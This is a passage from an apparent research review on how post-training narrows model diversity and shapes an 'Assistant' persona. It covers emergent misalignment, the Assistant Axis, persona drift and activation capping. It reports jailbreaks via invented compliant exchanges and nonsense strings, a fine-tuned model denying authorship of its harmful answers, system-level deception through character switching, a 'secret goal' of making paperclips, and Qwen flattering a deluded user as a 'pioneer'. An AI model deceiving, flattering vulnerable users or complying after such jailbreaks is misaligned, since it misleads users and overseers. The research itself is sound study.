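The size of the estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For an answer of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the sum. With β at 0.1, the power would be 1.03, which would hardly change the probabilities. With β at 0.001, it would be 3.85. The ratings therefore support the direction of the effect, but the power of 3 in the example is only an illustration.

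### Asking for several answers at once

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared ten models with human writers on prompts from a Reddit forum. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. Neither raising the temperature nor giving instructions about what to avoid did much to restore variety in the stories' content.

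Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, so asking for a joke produces one well-worn joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes produces a varied set. When asked to name a US state, models kept naming California and Texas. When asked for states with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to each state's frequency in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

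The paper measures how much variety verbalized sampling recovers in Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The models continued poems, and the diversity score measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After DPO, ordinary prompting kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8%.

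This suggests that post-training hides much of the base model's distribution without erasing it. But the recovery doesn't prove that the old distribution is intact. A model writing five jokes in one reply can avoid repeating itself because the earlier jokes are in its input, so the jokes can vary whether or not they match what the base model would have written. Human judges rated jokes requested as a list almost as diverse as those from verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. On a scale of 1 to 4, diversity was 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For poems and stories, most of the improvement came only when the prompt asked for probabilities. The result for US states is better evidence that the older distribution survives, because that test compared the model's figures with pretraining text and not just with one another.

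The Tulu scores are some evidence against typicality bias as the main explanation for the fall in diversity. About 70% of the fall happened during supervised fine-tuning, before the model was trained on any preference comparisons.

### Blaming the objective

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that collapse would happen even with unbiased raters. They start from the same solution, p\*, and compare two answers:

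ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = ln(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ÷ β

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and their ratio stays the same as in the base model, so training neither sharpens the distribution nor makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one. If the rewards differ even slightly, dividing by a small β greatly magnifies the difference. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as common, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another that was equally probable in the base model becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

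A small difference in reward can favour any answer, whereas typicality bias always favours answers that were already likely under the base model. Suppose the least likely of the three answers in the earlier example, at 0.2, gets a reward 0.05 higher than the other two. Its probability rises to 0.40 with β at 0.05. With β at 0.01 it rises to 0.97, so the distribution still collapses, but onto the answer that was originally the least likely.

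The two accounts are compatible, since typicality bias is one way for small differences in reward to arise, but they imply different remedies. Removing the bias from the ratings would set α to zero. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, however, the objective would still magnify any remaining differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective. It identifies maximising average reward as the source of the pressure, and treats the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure.

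GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because with equal rewards the optimal solution keeps the base model's ratio between the two numbers, and a run that settled on 2 had moved away from that ratio. So the training process must also reduce variety in some way that the optimal solution doesn't account for.

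To fix this, they reward every answer above a quality threshold with a common score minus β × ln p(y), so rarer answers get higher rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, this amounts to setting α to −β, which makes the power zero and all good answers equally likely. With this change, many of the runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

### Tests on open models

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where variety disappears. The researchers studied three versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and checkpoints. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. For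 15 tasks, the researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

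The largest losses came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither preference pairs nor a reward, so neither explanation accounts for them. Karouzos and colleagues link the loss to narrow training examples, since a model that copies two similar teachers learns their limited range. The comparison between the Think and Instruct versions is confounded because training for the Instruct version began from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint.

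RL-Zero kept most of its variety after reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, so the objective doesn't always cause a severe collapse in practice. But RL-Zero also learned less. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, while Think solved 93%. The objective had a larger effect where the reward applied directly. On the same problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

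Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On a programming test, they accounted for more than 90% of the loss. On a test of following precise instructions, however, 83% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language model used as a judge chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

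Studies of an earlier model, OLMo 2, also find losses at every stage. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured how hard it was for a base model to predict one answer after seeing the others. The 7B model's answers became easier to predict after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, OLMo 2's error in reproducing a requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over the same three stages. More training alone is not the cause, because a Qwen model that went through trillions of further tokens of pretraining, mostly without instructions, did no worse than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.54. Studies disagree about the effect of supervised fine-tuning.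 *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The breadth of the fine-tuning data may explain the difference.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot restore the lost diversity on its own. They stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, and diversity stayed as low as before. They did not try verbalized sampling, so their result does not contradict the recovery of diversity in Tulu 3.

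Stories from current models suggest that collapse does more than strengthen what the base model already favoured. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 11 words, among them "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", turned up in 88.3% of them. These words are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining data. They occur in preference data that all four models probably learned from, but such stories are a small minority there too. Small differences in reward could have made them common, because they can raise the probability of an answer that was rare to begin with. None of these studies retrained a model on preference data with the typicality bias removed, so it is still unknown how much of the collapse the bias causes.

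## The default as one character among many

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on subjects the training examples never mention. Listing which tokens became more or less probable does not explain why these changes occur together, so many researchers describe fine-tuning in terms of character. On this view, a model can play many characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them.

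A widely discussed version of the idea is the persona selection model, a theory that Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic published in February 2026. They don't claim that it is original. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that a base model simulates whatever characters fit its text, and another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, applied similar ideas to the assistant character in *the void* (2025). *LLMs roleplay characters*, a plain introduction to the theory, recommends both essays.

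### From many characters to one assistant

To continue a story plausibly, a model has to take account of what the characters want and know. In one story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been quietly pursuing the same job for months. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining on a vast amount of text teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from science fiction. The model also learns how probable each kind of character is in a given context. In a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the Assistant could be many different characters, some of them rude or manipulative.

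Post-training narrows the range of characters the Assistant could be. Each training example shows the Assistant responding to an input in a certain way, which, under the theory, is evidence about its character. Training on the example gives more weight to characters who would respond that way and less to those who would not.

Fine-tuning still leaves a distribution over characters, so chance and the text of a conversation can change which one appears. Marks and colleagues use this to explain a known way around safety training, in which a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the Assistant agrees to harmful requests. The exchanges are strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to anything, so the model writes the next reply as that character would.

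If this is right, we can predict a tuned model's behaviour by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do. The theory also explains some odd behaviour that no developer would have rewarded. Claude has written about "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why people crave sugar. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished it with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably took the goal from its pretraining text.

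Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a tuned model does. They accept that post-training can also teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later. They also allow that the Assistant may differ between contexts, and that a model may play it badly or leave the character altogether. When given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, apparently because it treated the input as part of a program.

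### Updating on a piece of flawed code

An invented example shows how training examples could work as evidence. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.95 to the Assistant being helpful and competent, 0.04 to it being careless and 0.01 to it being malicious. In a training example, a user asks for ordinary code and the Assistant writes code with a security flaw. Suppose a helpful character would do this with probability 0.001, a careless one with probability 0.05 and a malicious one with probability 0.5.

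Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.00095, 0.002 and 0.005. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00795, gives the new probabilities. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation with a careless character who is as likely as a malicious one to write the flaw.

| Character | Start | After one example | After two | After one, careless likelihood 0.5 | After two, careless likelihood 0.5 |
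|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.95 | 0.12 | under 0.001 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| Careless | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With the first set of likelihoods, the malicious character goes from least probable to most probable after a single example. It is ten times as likely as the careless character to produce the flaw, so each further example multiplies the odds of malice against carelessness by ten. If the user had asked for the flaw, all three characters would be about equally likely to supply it, and their probabilities would hardly change. Marks and colleagues give this explanation for inoculation prompting, a training method in which the prompt explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour.

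Real training is messier than this calculation. It changes the weights in many small steps, and thousands of similar training examples are not independent pieces of evidence. The calculation shows which way the probabilities should move, but not how far they will move in a real model.

### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

Marks and colleagues draw much of the support for their theory from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. A commenter on their post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. If models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, the commenter argued, supporters would have said that the theory predicted it, because most people who write insecure code mean no harm and have never learned to write secure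 code. The commenter wanted predictions made before anyone had seen the results.

The right-hand columns of the table illustrate this objection. When careless and malicious characters are equally likely to write the flaw, the flawed code isn't evidence for one over the other, so carelessness stays four times as probable as malice however many examples the model sees.

Marks replied that the code in the experiment did not look like ordinary incompetence. The Assistant filled in only a few lines of each program, and those lines always contained a vulnerability. Marks estimated that about a sixth of the examples inserted, unasked, a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. Another example, for an app that handles medical records, passed users' data to a function whose documentation warns against doing so. Marks thought this behaviour was more associated with malice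 or sarcasm than with good intentions. Marks wrote that a null result would not have been strong evidence against the theory, but that it would have been absurd to count it as support.

Marks also cited an experiment in which a model trained to use outdated bird names began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Old bird names are much stronger evidence of a 19th-century writer than of a modern one, so it is hard to see how the theory could have predicted no change in the model's other answers.

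The reader accepted most of the point about birds, admitting that explaining away a null result there would require a far-fetched online subculture that uses archaic bird names for fun. The reader did not accept the point about code, because inexperienced programmers make dangerous mistakes every day, and some loosen file permissions just to clear an error message. Marks agreed that the training also makes an incompetent Assistant more probable, and that broadly malicious behaviour is still quite rare in the resulting models.

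Marks's best argument is that the experiments measured whether malicious behaviour increased, which can happen without malice becoming the most probable explanation. Even in the right-hand columns, where carelessness is more probable, the probability of malice rises from 0.01 to about 0.20. It rises whenever a malicious character is more likely than the average character to write the code. This answers the base-rate objection, because a rare trait can become much more common while remaining rare.

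It does not fully answer the complaint about explaining results afterwards. If malice had started at 0.0001 in the right-hand columns, it would have ended at about 0.0025, and a test of a few hundred answers could easily have missed it. A supporter could then have explained the lack of visible change by saying the starting probability was tiny. The theory gives a firm prediction only if someone estimates the starting probabilities and the likelihoods before running the experiment, and nobody in this exchange had done so.

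### Is there anything behind the character?

Anthropic is confident that the Assistant's character is important to how current assistants behave, but less sure that it explains all of their behaviour. This matters for safety because if everything a model does comes from the character, making the model safe largely means giving it a good character.

On one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. A popular internet image shows this as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system running a program, and any goals belong to the character it simulates.

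Marks and colleagues also describe a position in between, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could play a knowledgeable character most of the time and, when the Olympics come up, switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case the system as a whole deceives the user even though no character lies, so someone who checked only whether the characters were honest would miss the deception.

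Two arguments favour the simulator end of the range. The first is that post-training seems to change relatively little of what a base model has learned, as the token comparisons by Lin and colleagues also suggest. There are exceptions, since Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability that their base models lacked. The second argument is that developers reward responses that a helpful and knowledgeable person might give. A model that can already simulate people can fit this data by adapting that ability, which should be easier than building a new source of goals.

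Some behaviour is hard to imagine from any character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no and then yes in the same answer. Strings of apparent nonsense can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to poor acting. A model that can't count letters can't play an Assistant who can, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who gets it right. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the same explanation could cover almost any inhuman behaviour, so these cases do little to test the theory.

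In a more informative experiment, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on an imaginary coin toss, a harmless one about dice for heads or one about poisoning a city's water for tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the researchers had Claude continue it. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave heads and tails about equal probability.

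The model was completing the user's words here, so a neutral simulator whose training had changed only the Assistant should have treated the coin as fair. However, the result doesn't show that the network has goals of its own, because the Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related idea, that a shared default persona keeps influencing a model when its prompt gives it another role. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations give little evidence for one view over another.

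### What long reinforcement learning might do

The theory could also become less accurate over time, because a model learns its characters in pretraining and developers are spending more and more on the later stages. A commenter quoted with *A case for model persona research* argues that this has already changed current models. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, a model acts, receives the results and acts again. The commenter expects any system that learns to predict in such a loop to develop a concept of itself and some ability to pursue goals. Such a model could still play arbitrary characters, but its central "I" would be partly unlike anyone in the pretraining text.

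Another reader of the original post expected reinforcement learning to gradually distort the Assistant rather than replace it. Marks compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestral structure but have become very different. On this view, the Assistant would still descend from a pretraining character, but knowing that character would not help much in predicting how the Assistant behaves.

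Marks and colleagues report that the theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and offer no measurement. They also note a trend in the other direction. Newer pretraining data contains a lot of text about earlier chatbots, so the characters available to a base model now include AI assistants much like the one its developer wants.

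*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that tuned models match human behaviour less well than their base models do, and that the gap is wider in newer models. This is some evidence that post-training moves the Assistant away from human characters, but it isn't decisive. A model that settled on a single very human character would also match a varied population less well than a base model that can play everyone.

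### Tests since the theory appeared

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, predicted that if the Assistant is a character the base model already knows, a base model should be able to recognise traits in a tuned model's writing.

Amram told a tuned 7B model, Olmo 3, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest because this was not the occasion to act on that desire. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do when given too much change, and Amram removed every answer that looked harmful or unusual. Amram used the base model to calculate the probability of each remaining answer after two different introductions, one describing an assistant who secretly wants to harm the user and the other an ordinary assistant. In Bayes' rule, the difference between the logarithms of these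 two probabilities is the weight of evidence the answer gives for one description over the other. Amram added up this difference over 30 answers.

AUC, the measure of success, is the chance that a set of answers from the secretly harmful model scores higher than a set from the ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The base model reached 0.94. When Amram asked models directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and the tuned Olmo model, which had written them, reached 0.36. A base model from another family, Qwen, reached 0.82 on the same answers, so the association between the character and the writing appears in more than one network.

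The base model could tell a secret wish to harm from a secret wish to befriend the user, with a score of 0.88. Detecting unusual instructions would not explain this, though it could explain why an introduction that mentioned an unspecified hidden intention also picked out answers from a model whose prompt was about loving owls. A more serious limitation is that Amram gave the model these intentions in a prompt, whereas the persona selection model is mainly a theory of what training does.

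Amram's method could also quantify the argument about insecure code. A researcher could have a base model score the flawed programs twice, once after an introduction describing a careless programmer and once after one describing a malicious programmer, and use the scores to predict the effect of training on those programs. The scores would need adjusting, because Amram found that such scores overstate the strength of the evidence.

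Other researchers have looked for the characters inside the network. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds activation patterns for particular traits early in pretraining, and these patterns can still change the finished assistant's behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had already identified a "toxic persona" pattern that plays a large part in the effects of harmful fine-tuning. Both results suggest that post-training reuses characters from pretraining, as the theory holds.

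Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the theory that harmful training spreads because a model treats the examples as evidence about their author. The rival explanation is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. Before any harmful training, Nadaf found a small set of activation patterns in a 14B Qwen model that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these patterns throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns left it at 27.5%.

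This favours the first explanation, but the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf may have prevented it from playing any bad character. Nadaf also compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The first training step pushed the model slightly further towards harmful answers when the code lacked the educational framing. But after 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave harmful answers at least as often as the others. The patterns also came from a model that had already been through post-training, so they may not date from pretraining.

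According to the theory, training examples are evidence about the Assistant in particular. A result in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. Training on harmful documents written by people did not reliably make models broadly harmful, but training on questions and answers derived from the same documents did. Hateful material is evidence about its human author when it appears in an essay, but about the Assistant when it appears in the Assistant's replies. Similarly, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) finds that training on ethical answers in a narrow area improves safety in many others.

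The effect of fine-tuning depends on more than the content of the examples. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained persona appears in its training domain with how often it appears elsewhere. When training updated only a few layers of the network, unsafe behaviour spread more readily if those were earlier layers than if they were later ones. If training consisted only of weighing evidence about the Assistant, the choice of layers should make no difference.

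The theory also leaves open how coherent the new character will be. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32B Qwen model on six kinds of harmful material and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the well-behaved description every time, although they too gave harmful answers. The model trained on insecure code also tended to deny writing its harmful answers. When shown one alongside a substitute, it picked its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

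A malicious character might lie about being malicious, so a supporter could reconcile both patterns with the theory. But this is again an explanation after the fact, and it would not explain why training on bad legal advice produces a liar while training on bad financial advice does not. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour and self-description can change separately. That seems more likely than a single malicious character, though their evidence from activations is preliminary and looks the same in both groups of models.

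Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at either end of the scale. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Answers also became less consistent when a model answered the same question again as the same character. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, but insecure code made it worse in all four model families. If training had changed only the Assistant's character, the answers in the other 100 roles would have stayed the same.

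## Where the default persona sits inside a model, and how conversations move it

If the default persona is one character among many, a model's activations should differ when it plays the Assistant and when it plays someone else. Lu and colleagues looked for this difference in three tuned models with open weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They found a direction in the activations, which they call the Assistant Axis, that separates the default persona from nearly all the other roles they tried. A model's position along this axis can change during a conversation even though its weights stay the same, a change called persona drift.

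### From 275 roles to one direction

At each layer of a network, the activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat the list as the coordinates of a point, so similar activations lie close together, and the difference between two points has a length and a direction.

Lu and colleagues first drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, such as editor, consultant, jester, ghost and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. The researchers combined each prompt with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether the model answering had played the role fully, played it partly while still presenting itself as an AI, or not played it at all. The researchers discarded the answers in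 the last group.

For each role, they then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the tokens of the remaining answers and called the result a role vector. They averaged full and partial performances of a role separately, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. Averaging over so many answers removes most of what is specific to one question and keeps what the answers in that role have in common.

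The next step was principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise how a set of points differ. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that accounts for most of the remaining spread. It took four components to account for 70% of the variation among role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

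In all three models, the first component had fantastical or bohemian characters, such as the bard and the ghost, at one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. Directions in different networks cannot be compared number by number, so the researchers compared where the roles fell along each one. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Correlations were lower for the later components. For the third, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost uncorrelated with either.

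Lu and colleagues placed the default persona on this map using its average activations on the same questions. They measured its position on each component on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme role at each end. The default persona was close to an extreme on the first component, 0.03 from one end, but not on the next nine, where it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

The axis is simpler than the first component, as it is just the average activations for the default persona minus the average for all the fully played roles. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (7, 5) in default answers and (3, 2) across the roles. The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the axis's direction, (0.8, 0.6). An answer's position along the axis, called its projection, is 0.8 times its first activation plus 0.6 times its second. This puts the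 default at 8.6 and the average role at 3.6. An answer with activations (5, 5) is at 7, about two thirds of the way from the average role to the default.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. At the middle layer of each model, the similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71. Lu and colleagues recommend using the subtraction to find the axis in other models, because the first component there might measure something else.

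### How much of the model the axis describes

The components describe differences between roles, which are only part of what activations contain. On 18,777 answers to ordinary chatbot conversations, all the persona components together explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model, so the first component alone must explain less. The remaining variation probably reflects the answers' topics and sentence structure.

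Lu and colleagues also tested whether the components exist before post-training. They ran the base version of Gemma 2 on answers written by the tuned version and repeated the analysis. The first three components were nearly the same in both models, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models were processing the same words. It shows that a base model represents the difference between a bard's prose and a consultant's much as the tuned model does, but a base model does not favour the consultant by default.

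A second test used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it writes. The researchers took the axis from tuned models, steered base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant end, and had these models complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model, in which the Assistant derives from characters in the pretraining text.

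In tuned models, steering changed how fully the model took on a role. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma invented non-human ones more often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style regardless of the prompt.

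OpenAI had found something similar in a different kind of model, using a different method. In December 2025, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a pattern in GPT-4o that is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Suppressing the pattern made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", while strengthening it made them clear, neutral and practical. Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened the pattern, and restoring it reduced harmful answers to below 1%. However, suppressing it in the original model did little to make that model harmful. Weakening the default persona therefore seems to remove a protection against harmful behaviour without creating a harmful persona.

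*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, keeps much of the Assistant when it plays another role, although the axis might suggest that it leaves the Assistant behind. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. The model answered as itself, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or as the author of a story. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the answers from the Assistant and from each of the four characters. Features of this kind were almost absent when the model wrote about characters in a story. When the model played a role, it added the role's own traits to the Assistant's, along with features that make the writing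 more immersive.

### The axis in other languages

All of Lu and colleagues' prompts were in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen 3 32B with prompts translated into 30 other languages. It used only 30 roles and 50 questions, but in English these were enough to reproduce the published axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964, so the English result does not depend on the exact list of roles.

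The axes in other languages matched the English one less closely, with similarities ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaging 0.743. Noise explains only part of this, since two separate Swahili runs matched each other at 0.886. The match was generally better for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception at only 0.62, although Qwen's developer is Chinese and has probably trained it on a great deal of Chinese text.

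Qwen also played roles less convincingly in languages with little text. It gave a fully in-character answer 82% of the time in the best-resourced languages and 38% in the least-resourced. That could distort the axis, but the pattern remained when Yoo and colleagues used every answer, including those not fully in character. They did not have people check the machine translations.

In each of the other languages, the default persona was closer to the role-playing end of the English axis than it was in English. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Assistant is less secure in those languages. However, activations differ between languages for many reasons, and if a language's own axis points in a very different direction, a low position on the English axis may be only weak evidence about the persona.

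### Conversations that move the model

To track how models move along the axis during conversations, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the users. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic, and the model being tested had no system prompt. They ran 100 conversations, each up to 15 turns long, of each of four kinds: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI.

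The models moved slightly during the coding and writing conversations but stayed within their usual range. They moved much further towards the role-playing end during the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then looked at which messages came before answers near each end. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the Assistant end. Four kinds of message moved them away: personal disclosures by a vulnerable user, requests to write in a particular voice, pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings, and demands that it describe its experience, such as "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

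The meaning of a user's message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. An answer's position therefore depends mostly on the message it responds to, and a conversation drifts because its messages become more personal or more insistent. The model's replies contribute too, since they affect what the user writes next. "Drift" is a slightly misleading name because it suggests that each emotional message pushes the model a little further, in which case the message should predict the size of the push.

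A conversation can also move a model back toward the Assistant end. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen began in an assigned role far from that end, and a series of requests for practical explanations brought it back to its usual range.

Earlier research on drift mostly concerned characters assigned by a system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B, talking to another copy of itself, moved away from such a character within eight rounds. Li and colleagues explained this by saying that a model attends less to its system prompt as a conversation gets longer. This can't explain the drift in the simulated conversations, where the models had no system prompt.

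Other research suggests the movement can be sudden. Danilov and colleagues found two features in Gemma 3 that were active in most role-play and story-writing but rarely in ordinary answers. One was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's answers overall, but in 23% when the user expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. In these cases the model sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions. Gemma switched at once, while a Llama model moved gradually over several turns. Danilov and colleagues think this is related to drift along the Assistant Axis, though they did not measure both in the same conversations.

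### When drift does harm

Moving away from the default persona does not always lead a model to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request in the next turn. When the first answer was at the Assistant end of the axis, the model very rarely complied. Further away, the result depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained at most 27% of the variation.

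One case study shows how drift might affect a vulnerable person. A simulated user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen and grew more convinced that they had discovered something about it. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept pushing, its answers moved towards the role-playing end of the axis. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality and was "touching the edges of something real". It then called the user a pioneer.

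This is a single conversation with another AI playing the user, so it can't show how often such exchanges happen to real people. It also doesn't show that the drift caused the flattery. A model that had learned to agree with users would flatter this user even if the drift had no effect, and its activations would change along with its words. Better evidence comes from intervening on the activations and replaying the conversation.

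### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant end could make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when their projection falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v is the axis with a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the threshold. Suppose the threshold in the two-number example is 8. An answer with activations (5, 5) has a projection of 7, which is 1 too low, so the software adds the axis once. This gives (5.8, 5.6), which has a projection of 8. The default answer does not change because its projection is already 8.6. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for the projection. It does not change the parts of the activations at right angles to the axis, so the model can still represent what the conversation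 is about.

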